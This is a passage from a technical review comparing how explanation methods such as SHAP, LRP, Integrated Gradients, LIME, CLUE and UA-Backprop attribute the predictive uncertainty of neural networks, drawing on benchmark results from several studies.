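| Conveyance similarity, rank (higher) | 0.875 / 0.976 | 0.899 / 0.983 | 0.689 / 0.983 | 0.041 / 0.003 | 0.156 / 0.119 |

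LRP kept little of its lead over Gradient × Input. In Bley and colleagues' results for wine quality with dropout, the diagonal of CovLRP was ahead of the diagonal of CovGI by 0.043. Here the lead was 0.009 with dropout, and with dropconnect Gradient × Input was ahead by 0.001. If LRP does well because it smooths over irregular slopes, it should help less in a small network, which may have fewer of them. The two studies also chose their test examples differently, which may have contributed to the change.

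SHAP's rankings were nearly random, so it serves as an unintended control for the flipping test. It trailed the best explainer by only 0.104 with dropout and 0.05 with dropconnect, so the test had little ability to distinguish good explainers from one another.

A flipping score can also improve under a different estimator without the explanation getting better. SHAP's score improved by 0.278 when dropconnect replaced dropout, more than any other explainer's, although its rankings remained random. The improvement must come mainly from how the two variance estimates respond when features are removed.

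SHAP had the best relative input stability. It spread its scores almost evenly across features, so none was close to zero, and it avoided the large relative changes that tiny scores can produce for LRP and the gradient methods. This result doesn't count in SHAP's favour, because an explainer that gave every feature the same score for every wine would be perfectly stable.

LIME failed differently from SHAP. Its relative rank improvement averaged −2.01 under both estimators, far below the −0.65 expected from random rankings. The lowest possible average for 11 features is −2.02, reached when the abnormal feature always drops to last place. LIME therefore put the abnormal feature at or near the bottom almost every time, which is a systematic error rather than an effect of noisy sampling.

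One possible cause is that LIME gives less weight to altered inputs that are far from the original. Moving a feature four standard deviations back to its average produces such an input, so the linear model has little evidence about that feature. If the fitting procedure also shrinks weakly supported coefficients, the feature's score will be close to zero in every network. LIME would then miss the feature when explaining the prediction too, so the same fault would affect both tasks. Schiller and colleagues did not test this.

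On digits they replaced SHAP and LIME with GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at random points between reference inputs and the image:

| Measure | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × Input | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping (lower is better) | 0.748 / 0.512 | 0.749 / 0.503 | 0.748 / 0.504 | 0.745 / 0.490 |
| Complexity (lower) | 3.321 / 3.372 | 3.954 / 3.748 | 3.823 / 3.769 | 4.043 / 3.964 |
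| Relative rank improvement (higher) | −0.406 / −0.440 | −0.339 / −0.327 | −0.326 / −0.323 | −0.144 / −0.170 |
| Conveyance similarity, cosine (higher) | 0.949 / 0.980 | 0.548 / 0.992 | 0.083 / 0.993 | 0.854 / 0.780 |

The best explainer depends on the measure. LRP had the least complex attributions and the highest conveyance similarity under dropout, but the worst relative rank improvement. GradientSHAP had the best flipping score and rank improvement, but the most complex attributions. A ranking of explainers on predictions could match some of these orders but not all. Changing the explainer changed the flipping score by at most 0.022, while changing the estimator changed it by at least 0.236.

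The ranking reverses most clearly on conveyance similarity. Gradient × Input came last of the four explainers under dropout, with 0.083, and first under dropconnect, with 0.993. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.8. Much of this reversal may come from the measure rather than from Gradient × Input, because the measure's linear approximation is much more accurate for dropconnect applied only to the last layer. Schiller and colleagues also suspect that large neuron activations made the approximation unreliable under dropout.

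Repeatability could not separate the explainers on digits, because all of them had a rank correlation of 1.000 between runs, even GradientSHAP, which samples randomly. The black background may be part of the reason. An explainer that gives zero to the background, about four-fifths of the pixels, would have a rank correlation of about 0.98 even if it ordered the remaining pixels at random on each run.

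### Is SHAP's failure new?

SHAP's failure on wine quality may be specific to uncertainty, or the covariance method may worsen a weakness SHAP already has. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested SHAP on predictions instead of uncertainty. They explained the same prediction of the same trained model five times, changing only the random sampling. Each run filled in the unknown features from a new sample of 100 training examples, a size that the official SHAP tutorials commonly use.

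The rankings changed, though far less than on wine quality. For a neural network, the most important feature differed between two runs in 4.4% of comparisons on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes, both small datasets, and in 42.9% on Give Me Some Credit, which has records of 45,000 borrowers. The set of the three most important features differed in 28% of comparisons on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit.

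The attribution scores changed little between runs. The distance between two runs' scores almost never exceeded Hwang and colleagues' benchmark for random variation, even where the top three features changed often. SHAP showed the same pattern on wine quality, with good input stability but rankings that were not repeatable. When several features have similar scores, small errors can reorder them.

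In one German Credit case, the model gave an applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. One run attributed this to the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration, while another attributed it to savings, the current account and credit history. Over five runs, the score for savings ranged from 0.028 to 0.065, with a median of 0.055. If the errors are roughly normal, that range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.016, or 30% of the median.

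The covariance method would enlarge this error. If ten networks each explained this applicant with a fresh sample, their average score for savings would have an error of about 0.005, or 9%, which is tolerable in an explanation of the prediction. But the sampling would still add 0.016² to the variance of the score, however many networks there were. Real disagreement would make up even half of the measured variance only if the networks' true scores also differed by 30%. This applicant is an extreme case, since for the median applicant the same three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

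For uncertainty, the size of the sampling error matters relative to the real differences between models. Hwang and colleagues measured the differences between models by retraining with new random seeds, and the sampling error by resampling the training examples used in the explanation. On German Credit and Diabetes, retraining generally changed the explanations more. On Give Me Some Credit and a census dataset of about 46,000 people, resampling changed them more. A covariance computed with SHAP on either of these two larger datasets could therefore contain more sampling error than disagreement between models. Hwang and colleagues caution that their design did not control every source of randomness inside SHAP.

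When models are unlike one another, their explanations can vary far more between models than between repeated runs of the explainer on one model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), which compares SHAP explanations from trees and linear models, reports a variance of 0.145 between models and 0.007 between runs of KernelSHAP on one model. Differences between models are harder to separate from this run-to-run noise in an ensemble, because its networks have the same design and learn from the same data. Networks sampled by dropout are even more alike, since they share most of their weights. The same paper found no variation between runs of TreeSHAP, an exact version of SHAP for tree models, so an ensemble of tree models could avoid this noise.

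For LIME, *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations* (2021) had already separated variation due to random sampling from variation due to the model's own uncertainty. The covariance method adds the two together.

These results support the view that the covariance method worsens an existing fault. The evidence is indirect, because Schiller and colleagues did not report how repeatable SHAP was on predictions for the same wines, and Hwang and colleagues used different data and different versions of SHAP.

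Explanations of uncertainty may need different remedies from explanations of predictions. On Give Me Some Credit, using 1,600 training examples instead of 100 reduced the share of comparisons in which the top three changed from 49% to 19%, which should help with both tasks. Another remedy replaces the random sample with 100 typical examples found by clustering. This made the runs agree closely, but the result was often far from an explanation based on all the training data. For a decision tree, the top three differed from that reference in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random samples. Clustering replaces an error that changes between runs with one that stays nearly the same. If every network in an ensemble used the same clustered examples, much of that error could cancel in the covariance, so this version of SHAP might explain predictions worse and uncertainty better, though nobody has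 reported testing it.

SHAP can also explain uncertainty without the covariance step. Bley and colleagues applied Shapley value sampling directly to the ensemble's variance. On wine quality it scored 0.422 (lower is better), close to LRP at 0.416 and slightly better than Integrated Gradients at 0.423 and Gradient × Input at 0.432. With dropout it did worse, scoring 0.606, which put it behind all three but ahead of sensitivity analysis at 0.644.

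## Do rankings carry over when the true sources of noise are known?

Tests that remove features can mislead because nobody knows the correct attribution for a real model. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the noise themselves. Iversen and colleagues did this with tables and images in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, and applied several explainers directly to a network's variance output.

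### Five noise features among 75

Every feature in the synthetic table is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Seventy of them determine the mean through a weighted sum. The other five, $u_1$ to $u_5$, determine the standard deviation of the noise through a polynomial:

$$\sigma=\Bigl|\,\gamma_0+\sum_i\gamma_i u_i+\sum_{i\le j}\gamma_{ij}u_iu_j+\delta\,\Bigr| .$$

The coefficients $\gamma$ all have absolute values between 0.5 and 1, so none of the five features is negligible. The term $\delta$ is a small random error. The network had four hidden layers and was trained on 32,000 examples.

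When Iversen and colleagues applied SHAP to the variance output, the five noise features ranked highest. When they applied it to the mean output of the same network, none of the five ranked in the top ten. SHAP passed both tests, but the mean test was much easier to pass by chance. A random ranking would put the five noise features on top for the variance about once in 17 million tries. It would keep them out of the top ten for the mean 48% of the time, because 70 of the 75 features affect the mean.

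The researchers also tested Integrated Gradients, LRP and two methods made for uncertainty. One was InfoSHAP, their implementation of the approach in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, which applies SHAP to a second model trained to predict the first model's errors. The other was CLUE, which searches for a similar input with lower uncertainty and scores each feature by how much it changes. They averaged the size of each feature's scores over 200 test cases with high, random or low predicted uncertainty. The first figure in each cell is rank accuracy and the second is mass accuracy, and chance is about 0.07 for both:

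| Method | Most uncertain | Random | Least uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 / 0.54 | 1.00 / 0.54 | 1.00 / 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.44 | 0.98 / 0.19 |
| LRP | 1.00 / 0.48 | 0.97 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 0.23 |
| InfoSHAP | 0.60 / 0.11 | 0.55 / 0.10 | 0.58 / 0.11 |
| CLUE | 0.85 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.06 |

All three standard explainers identified nearly all the noise features when their results were averaged over many cases. They differed in how much importance they wrongly assigned to the other 70 features, especially where the model was confident. CLUE did no better than chance except on the most uncertain cases.

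### Accuracy on individual cases

Explaining single cases is harder. For these, Iversen and colleagues added three real datasets: Red Wine (1,599 wines), Ailerons (13,750 aircraft-control records) and LSAT (21,790 records of law students' academic performance). Nobody knows what causes the noise in these data, so they added five noise features to each dataset and used them to determine how much extra noise to add to the targets.

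In the simple version, the standard deviation of the added noise was the absolute sum of the five features. The complex version used the polynomial above. For the real datasets, it also repeated every training record 50 times, with new noise each time, to give the models more to learn from. This table shows rank accuracy, with the simple version first:

| Method | Red Wine | Ailerons | LSAT | Synthetic |
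|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.85 / 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.81 / 0.70 | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.38 |
| LRP | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.75 / 0.41 |
| InfoSHAP | 0.41 / 0.72 | 0.52 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.92 | 0.59 / 0.49 |
| CLUE | 0.38 / 0.65 | 0.41 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.07 / 0.07 |

SHAP came first or joint first in every column, and Integrated Gradients and LRP were never more than 0.03 apart. Results for mass accuracy were similar. On the simple synthetic data, SHAP scored 0.75, Integrated Gradients 0.50 and LRP 0.49. The LSAT scores look high partly because five of the nine features are noise features, so a random ranking would score up to 0.56, or less if each category counts as a separate feature.

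SHAP led in the tests by Iversen and colleagues but came last or nearly last on most measures in the wine-quality tests by Schiller and colleagues. The latter used SHAP with the covariance method, which counts sampling error as uncertainty, whereas Iversen and colleagues applied it directly to one output. The two studies also explained different kinds of uncertainty. But because SHAP's rank differed so much between the two settings, a user cannot tell from its record on predictions alone where it will rank on uncertainty.

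InfoSHAP's results support the same conclusion. Like SHAP, it computes Shapley values, but it explains a tree-based model of the errors instead of a network's variance output. On Red Wine with simple noise, it scored 0.41, compared with 0.85 for SHAP and a chance level of 0.31. The gap between InfoSHAP and SHAP is larger than the gap between SHAP and LRP when both explain the same network.

InfoSHAP improved greatly on Red Wine and Ailerons in the complex version, which changed the noise and added training data. On the synthetic data, where the amount of data stayed the same, complex noise lowered its score from 0.59 to 0.49. The extra data therefore seem to have caused the improvement. According to a caption in the paper, LRP and Integrated Gradients beat InfoSHAP in some complex settings, but in the figures InfoSHAP is ahead on rank accuracy in all four complex settings, and ahead or level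 on mass accuracy.

### Would predictions have given the same order?

Iversen and colleagues did not grade the three explainers on the mean of the synthetic data. The true mean is a linear function of features that average zero, so the three agree on it when the baseline is zero. This suggests that they would have been almost equal on predictions if the network learned the mean well, whereas they were far from equal on uncertainty.

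The shape of the variance can explain the difference. In a simplified case with one noise feature $u$, let the variance be $u^2$, which averages 1. At $u=0.1$, the variance is only 0.01. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the feature a score of 0.01, because it compares the input with a case that has no noise. SHAP compares the input with the average case and gives a score of −0.99, which shows that the feature is the reason for the low uncertainty. Like Integrated Gradients, LRP usually misses this, because it gives little or no relevance to features with values near zero.

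Such near-zero scores are common with Integrated Gradients. When $u$ is standard normal, its score is within 0.05 of zero about 18% of the time, compared with about 2% for SHAP. A noise feature with a score that small can easily rank below an irrelevant feature. This would explain why Integrated Gradients and LRP found the noise features on average but missed more of them in individual cases. It would also explain why their mass accuracy fell to 0.19 and 0.23 where the model was most confident, while SHAP's rose to 0.62.

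This account depends on the baseline, so Integrated Gradients might do better with a different one. It is also an untested inference from the design of the data. If it is right, the ranking on uncertainty came from a property of the variance that the mean does not share, so no test on the mean could have revealed that property.

### Faithfulness and robustness

Iversen and colleagues ran the faithfulness test described earlier, which disturbs the three highest-scoring features, on the real datasets without the planted noise. They left out LSAT because its features are mostly categories, and adding continuous noise to categories makes no sense. The table shows the change in the correlation between predicted variance and squared error, where a larger fall is better.

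| Method | Red Wine | Ailerons | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.003 | −0.171 | −0.158 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.001 | −0.139 | −0.167 |
| LRP | −0.004 | −0.083 | −0.154 |
| InfoSHAP | −0.001 | −0.099 | −0.082 |
| CLUE | −0.000 | −0.025 | −0.009 |

SHAP's lead disappears on the synthetic data, where all three standard explainers could fill the test's single three-item list with real noise features. But on Ailerons, SHAP did about twice as well as LRP, with Integrated Gradients between them. InfoSHAP's figures are not strictly comparable with the others because it explains a different model, whose uncertainty estimates may have correlated less strongly with the errors.

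All the changes on Red Wine are close to zero, which the researchers attribute to the small amount of data. They recommend choosing an explainer by checking its faithfulness on held-out data. On Red Wine, that check would not have shown which explainer to choose, even though SHAP was far ahead there when the researchers added noise from known sources.

The local Lipschitz estimate measured robustness using 100 small changes to each of 200 test cases. On LSAT, it used neighbouring cases instead. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were generally the most stable, and LRP, InfoSHAP and CLUE were less stable, though the order varied between datasets.

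LRP's result is unexpected because Bley and colleagues credited its lead on ensembles to its robustness. But they compared it with Gradient × Input, which uses the slope at a single point. Integrated Gradients averages slopes along a path, which smooths out small irregularities, so LRP could be more robust than Gradient × Input but less robust than Integrated Gradients.

### Two digits in one image

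MNIST+U is a version of the test that uses images. Each of its 500,000 images has two handwritten digits in different corners of a black square 64 pixels wide. For example, if an image has a white 7 and a grey 2, its target is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 2. A correct explanation therefore highlights the 7 for the prediction and the 2 for the uncertainty.

Iversen and colleagues measured how much of each explanation fell on each digit, counting a margin of two pixels around it. The share that fell elsewhere is what remains after subtracting the two digits' shares:

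| Explanation | Correct digit | Other digit | Elsewhere | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, LRP | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Variance, LRP | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| Variance, InfoSHAP | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Variance, SHAP | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Variance, CLUE | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Variance, Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.43 |

LRP is far ahead on images, although it only tied with Integrated Gradients on tables. SHAP led on tables but not on images. However, the researchers used different SHAP methods for the two, KernelSHAP on tables and DeepSHAP on images. DeepSHAP is a faster approximation that passes scores backwards through the network. Its result also varied a lot from picture to picture, with a standard deviation of 0.28 around its average of 0.54.

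The measure may also understate how well SHAP does. SHAP compares a picture with reference pictures, which have digits in other places, so it can give a black pixel a score for not being part of a digit. A third of SHAP's score fell outside both digits. Of the part that fell on a digit, about 80% was on the correct one, compared with about 75% for InfoSHAP and 61% for CLUE.

Iversen and colleagues link the poor result for Integrated Gradients to earlier research on images, which found that it highlights scattered pixels instead of the patterns behind a prediction. If that is the cause, a known weakness in explaining predictions has carried over to explaining uncertainty, as it should if rankings carry over. However, scattered pixels within the grey digit would still count towards the correct digit, so this weakness does not explain why 62% of the score landed on the wrong one.

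Brightness may be part of the reason. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope by its brightness. Black pixels therefore score exactly zero, which fits the 0.00 in the table. A small, meaningless slope also produces a larger score on the white digit than on the grey one. This puts credit on the wrong digit when the method explains the variance. The white digit is the correct one for the mean, so the same bias would raise accuracy there, and Integrated Gradients might have done well on the mean and badly on the variance in the same pictures. Swapping the colours of the two digits would show whether brightness matters.

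### Does an explainer pass on its strengths?

In their discussion, Iversen and colleagues write that "we inherit all the benefits and limitations of these methods". The only limitation they name in that sentence is the amount of computation required, which certainly carries over. Read more broadly, their statement is the clearest case for transfer in this literature.

A network learns its variance output from data, much as it learns its mean, so an explainer that can trace the mean back to the right inputs should often be able to do the same for the variance. LRP's scores of 0.96 and 0.94 fit this well.

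But MNIST+U makes transfer unusually easy. The image network has separate encoders for the mean and the variance, and each must use one digit and ignore the other. Explaining the variance is therefore almost the same task as explaining the mean, except that the relevant digit has a different colour. If the two outputs shared hidden layers, an explainer would also have to separate the signals used for the mean from those used for the variance. The networks for tabular data did share hidden layers, and LRP had no advantage over Integrated Gradients on them.

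Keeping the mean and noise features apart also simplifies the task. Iversen and colleagues separated them to grade the explanations unambiguously, but they expect the two groups to overlap in real data. When features overlap, an explainer has to estimate how much a shared feature contributes to each output, whereas in MNIST+U it only has to find the right corner.

The greatest gap in the evidence is that only LRP has a score on the mean, and one explainer is too few to test whether rankings carry over. If Integrated Gradients had also scored 0.38 on the mean, the results would support the idea that they do, whereas a score of 0.95 would be strong evidence against it.

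### Faces with the glasses withheld

Bley and colleagues created a known cause of epistemic uncertainty by leaving eyeglasses or hats out of an ensemble's training photographs. A companion dataset of 30,000 photographs outlines each visual feature, so the researchers could add up the scores that fell on glasses, hair or skin. Fine-tuning reduced the uncertainty that CovLRP attributed to the missing feature and raised accuracy from 97.9% to 98.2% for glasses and from 98.0% to 98.3% for hats.

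The cause of uncertainty is known less exactly here than in MNIST+U. People who wear glasses may differ from others in age or hairstyle, so withholding their pictures may also withhold some of those features. The test uses only the pictures whose uncertainty fell most after fine-tuning. Glasses are a likely cause of the uncertainty in these pictures, but these are also the pictures in which the result should look clearest.

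Testing several explainers this way would still not have measured transfer. The networks classified people as male or female, and no outline shows which pixels should matter for that prediction, so the correct explanation is known only for the uncertainty.

### Exact answers from small games

In simple games, researchers can calculate the correct explanation for both a prediction and its uncertainty. In *EXPOSURE*, Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play tic-tac-toe and a 4 × 4 version of Minesweeper. They used Shapley values to measure how much each square contributed to a move's expected result and to the uncertainty about that result. The boards have only nine and 16 squares, so they could go through every possible set of visible squares, 512 for tic-tac-toe and 65,536 for Minesweeper.

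They split the uncertainty in two. Let $G$ be the result of the game, $o_C$ the visible squares, $O$ the complete board and $Q(O)$ the expected result given that board. For a particular move,

$$\mathrm{Var}(G\mid o_C)=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(Q(O)\mid o_C\bigr)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(G\mid O)\mid o_C\bigr].$$

The first term is the uncertainty from hidden squares, and it is zero when the whole board is visible. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the whole board were visible, for example because the opponent plays at random. Neither is epistemic in the sense used for ensembles, since a perfectly trained agent would still have both.

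The three methods in the comparison all use the same Shapley formula but estimate its inputs differently. EXPOSURE learns a probability distribution over the hidden squares and uses it to fill them in. A "mask-aware" agent learns from partly hidden boards and predicts the result directly. The third method trains a separate "surrogate" network to imitate an ordinary agent's estimates when some squares are hidden. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's Shapley values and the exact ones in tic-tac-toe:

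| Opponent and method | Expected result | Uncertainty from hidden squares | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random: EXPOSURE | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Random: mask-aware agent | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random: surrogate | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Stronger: EXPOSURE | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Stronger: mask-aware agent | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Stronger: surrogate | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.59 |

Each method therefore has a score on predictions and a score on uncertainty, which is rare in this literature. EXPOSURE came first on both in tic-tac-toe and in Minesweeper, where it scored 0.80 for the expected result and 0.82 for the remaining uncertainty. The other two methods ranked in the same order on both scores in Minesweeper but often changed places in tic-tac-toe. Against the stronger opponent, the surrogate was second on the expected result and third on both kinds of uncertainty. Against the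 random opponent, it was third on the expected result and second on the uncertainty from hidden squares.

These scores are some evidence that rankings carry over, but only among versions of SHAP, since explainers such as LRP and Integrated Gradients weren't compared here. They suggest that a better way of filling in unknown features improves explanations of both predictions and uncertainty. To check whether EXPOSURE led only because its agent had learned better estimates of $Q$, Farhadyar and colleagues took each agent's own $Q$ and filled in the hidden squares in the same way for all of them. The correlations then differed by at most 0.06, so most of the lead seems to come from how the methods handle hidden squares. The exact answers also depend on each agent's own estimates for complete boards, so the scores measure faithfulness to the agent rather than knowledge of the game.

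Against the random opponent, the mask-aware agent was only 0.01 behind EXPOSURE on the expected result, but 0.21 behind on the uncertainty from hidden squares. The way it calculates that uncertainty probably contributes to the larger gap. The mask-aware agent and the surrogate both estimate the average of $Q^2$ and subtract the square of the average of $Q$. If these are 0.82 and 0.81, the variance is 0.01, but a 1% error in the first number changes it to about 0.002 or 0.018. EXPOSURE instead completes the board many times and takes the variance of $Q$ across the completed boards, so it doesn't have to subtract one separately learned estimate from another.

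## Why did some researchers build separate methods for uncertainty?

Between 2020 and 2023, three groups working mainly on image classifiers argued that explainers designed for predictions should not be applied to uncertainty unchanged, and built their own methods. Their experiments support a narrower claim, that the usual settings of those explainers, especially the reference image, suit predictions better than uncertainty. The broader argument, if correct, would mean that an explainer's performance on predictions is a poor guide to its performance on uncertainty.

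### Searching for a more certain input

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, looked for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model certain. Their method, CLUE, uses a second network, a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short code $z$ and can decode such codes into realistic images. If $\mu(z)$ is the decoded image and $x_0$ the original, CLUE searches for the code that minimises

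$$\mathcal{L}(z)=\mathcal{H}(\mu(z))+d(\mu(z),x_0),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the model's uncertainty and $d$ the distance between the two images. The search starts from the original's own code and runs for at most 35 steps. The explanation is the difference between the final image and the original. For example, a handwritten 9 with a gap in its loop might also be a 4. CLUE might close the gap, and the added pixels would then show where the uncertainty came from.

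The researchers avoided slopes partly because an image has hundreds of pixels, and most ways of changing them make it look less like a digit. When they moved an uncertain digit one step in the direction that reduced its uncertainty fastest, the model became confident but the image looked noisy. Slopes combined over the whole test set looked like white noise.

They also objected that LIME and SHAP need someone to choose a class to explain, which is awkward when several classes are about equally likely. Both methods also score only what is in the image. For example, with a black reference image, SHAP gives no score to a black pixel, so it would miss the gap in the 9.

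The first objection does not hold for direct application, because entropy already combines all the classes. Antorán and colleagues drew LIME and SHAP maps for the three most likely classes, so they were comparing CLUE with explanations of predictions. They left a numerical comparison to future work. The objection about missing strokes is more serious. A black reference works reasonably well for explaining why a network recognised a 9, because the strokes are the evidence, but a missing stroke may be what causes the uncertainty.

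In numerical tests, the researchers compared CLUE with a single step along the slope and with U-FIDO, which replaces selected features with plausible values. They generated artificial data from a known model so they could check whether each change reduced the real uncertainty. The score ranged from 0 (best) to 1 and combined the reduction in uncertainty with the size of the change. On images of digits, CLUE scored 0.26 for epistemic and 0.27 for aleatoric uncertainty, while the slope scored 0.66 and 0.68. On data with fewer features, the slope sometimes scored better. For aleatoric uncertainty on wine quality, it scored 0.03 and CLUE scored 0.14, so the case against slopes applies mainly to images.

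The researchers also tested whether the explanations helped people. Machine-learning graduate students saw one uncertain case and one certain case, then guessed whether the model would be certain about a third. Ten students used each method. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had produced the certain case, 62% when it was chosen at random and 53% when it came from the slope. The slope was worse than no explanation. The study did not include Integrated Gradients, LIME or SHAP.

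CLUE's explanations depend on its autoencoder. A small autoencoder smooths away the odd details that made the image uncertain, so CLUE highlights whatever the autoencoder can't reproduce. There can also be more than one explanation for the same case. For one woman in a dataset on reoffending, changing either her charge and prior convictions or her sex and age group made the model certain. *δ-CLUE* (2021) therefore returns a set of possible changes, and *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a version that summarises them for people auditing a model. CLUE also did poorly in most of the later tests against known noise.

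### A better reference image for Integrated Gradients

Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, objected to CLUE's last step. They argued that a pixel can change a lot between the original image and the more certain one without having contributed much to the uncertainty. They kept the search for a more certain image, but used that image as the baseline for a version of Integrated Gradients.

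Their method first finds a realistic image $x^0$ that resembles the original, has the same predicted class and has almost no uncertainty. It then draws a straight line between the codes of the two images and decodes the points along it, so that each intermediate image also looks realistic. A short extra segment corrects small errors in the autoencoder's copy of the original. If $x(t)$ is the image at point $t$ on this path, pixel $i$ receives

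$$\int_0^1\frac{\partial H(x(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i(t)}{dt}\,dt .$$

The scores add up to $H(x)-H(x^0)$, which is almost the whole uncertainty because $H(x^0)$ is close to zero. With an ordinary black baseline, the total would also depend on the model's uncertainty about a black image.

Perez and colleagues wrote that ordinary SHAP and Integrated Gradients "adapt poorly" to uncertainty. To test this, they blurred the highest-scoring pixels and recorded the largest share of the entropy that this removed. The table gives that share, where higher is better, after blurring had removed 5% of the image's information for digits and clothes, and 10% for three questions about faces.

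| Method | Digits | Clothes | Smiles | Arched eyebrows | Bags under eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.508 | 0.196 | 0.085 | 0.104 | 0.131 |
| Integrated Gradients, more certain baseline | 0.872 | 0.431 | 0.215 | 0.244 | 0.179 |
| Perez and colleagues' method | 0.866 | 0.386 | 0.389 | 0.278 | 0.233 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.291 | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.102 | 0.076 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
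| SHAP | 0.319 | 0.222 | – | – | – |
| SHAP, more certain baseline | 0.683 | 0.302 | – | – | – |
| LIME | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| CLUE | 0.289 | 0.076 | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.010 |

Much of Integrated Gradients' poor performance came from its baseline. When the more certain image replaced that baseline, ordinary Integrated Gradients slightly beat the new method on digits and clothes. The new method's realistic path helped only on faces, where a straight line between two images passes through unrealistic ones. Even with its usual baseline, Integrated Gradients did better on all five tasks than CLUE, which was built for uncertainty.

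The results for the two variants of Integrated Gradients are evidence that a better explainer of predictions may not explain uncertainty better. Guided Integrated Gradients changes the pixels with the smallest slopes first to reduce noise, and Blur Integrated Gradients moves from a blurred image to a sharp one. Their designers intended both to explain predictions better than the original, but both explained uncertainty worse on every task in the table. This evidence is indirect because Perez and colleagues did not check whether the variants explained these networks' predictions better.

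The scores also depend on the test's settings. Very strong blurring takes the images too far from the training data and lowers every method's score, so Perez and colleagues tuned the blur separately for each task. The autoencoder's size mattered less once it was large enough. On digits, their method scored 0.738 with a code of four numbers, 0.845 with eight and 0.868 with 32.

### UA-Backprop

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (not the Wang group that studied lung-cancer screening) wanted a method that needed no generative model and no separate search for each image. Their 2023 paper, *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, presents UA-Backprop, which divides an ensemble's uncertainty in three steps.

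The first step divides it among the classes. Let $g_i^s$ be the probability that network $s$ gives to class $i$, and $\bar g_i$ the average over $S$ networks. The epistemic share of class $i$ is

$$U_i=-\bar g_i\log\bar g_i+\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S} g_i^s\log g_i^s .$$

In the earlier example of two classifiers that gave a patient probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each class gets half of the epistemic uncertainty of 0.368.

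The second step passes these amounts to the logits, the raw scores that each network converts into probabilities. Raising one logit raises its own class's probability and lowers the others, so the uncertainty of class $j$ has to be divided among all the logits. After simplification, logit $i$ receives the fraction

$$c_{j\to i}=\frac{\exp\bigl((\mathbf 1_{\{i=j\}}-g_i)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_k\exp\bigl((\mathbf 1_{\{k=j\}}-g_k)/\tau\bigr)} .$$

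These fractions add up to 1, so no uncertainty is lost. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly class $j$'s own logit is favoured. At $\tau=0.08$, the researchers' value for handwritten digits, the two logits of the first classifier would receive 0.170 and 0.198. At 0.55, their value for colour images, the logits would receive 0.115 and 0.253. The total is the same, but its division depends on $\tau$, which someone has to choose.

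The third step uses an ordinary explainer to find which pixels affect each logit. Wang and colleagues chose FullGrad, which takes the size of the Gradient × Input score and adds similar terms for the network's biases. UA-Backprop scales each logit's map so that it adds up to 1, then multiplies it by the uncertainty assigned to that logit. It then adds the maps for all the classes and averages over the networks. This takes one backward pass. UA-Backprop took 0.34 seconds to explain a digit and 0.46 seconds to explain a small colour photograph, while CLUE took 6.93 and 18.43 seconds.

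### Do their objections hold?

Wang and colleagues argued that extending existing explainers might not be enough. They pointed out that many explainers explain only one class and often fail where the model is both wrong and very uncertain. As with LIME and SHAP, this is a reason not to use an explanation of the predicted class as an explanation of uncertainty. It is not a reason to avoid applying an explainer directly to the uncertainty, and all of their own baselines used the slope of the uncertainty.

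Another objection was that uncertainty values are often small, so their slopes almost vanish. Small slopes alone don't change how pixels are ranked, because multiplying every score by the same small number leaves the order unchanged. But slopes can also vanish where uncertainty is large. For a single network choosing between two classes, the slope of the entropy contains the factor $z\,p(1-p)$, as shown earlier. At $p=0.5$, where the entropy is highest, $z$ is zero, so Gradient × Input gives every feature a score of zero. It would not have this problem if applied to the logit. UA-Backprop avoids the problem by using the slopes of the logits, and Integrated Gradients usually avoids it by averaging slopes. The epistemic part of an ensemble's entropy need not have a zero slope at $p=0.5$, so the problem may have mattered little in the researchers' own tests.

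They also wanted all scores to be positive, because they reasoned that imperfections in the data cause uncertainty. This rules out some correct explanations. For example, SHAP gives a noise feature a negative score when its value makes the outcome more certain than average.

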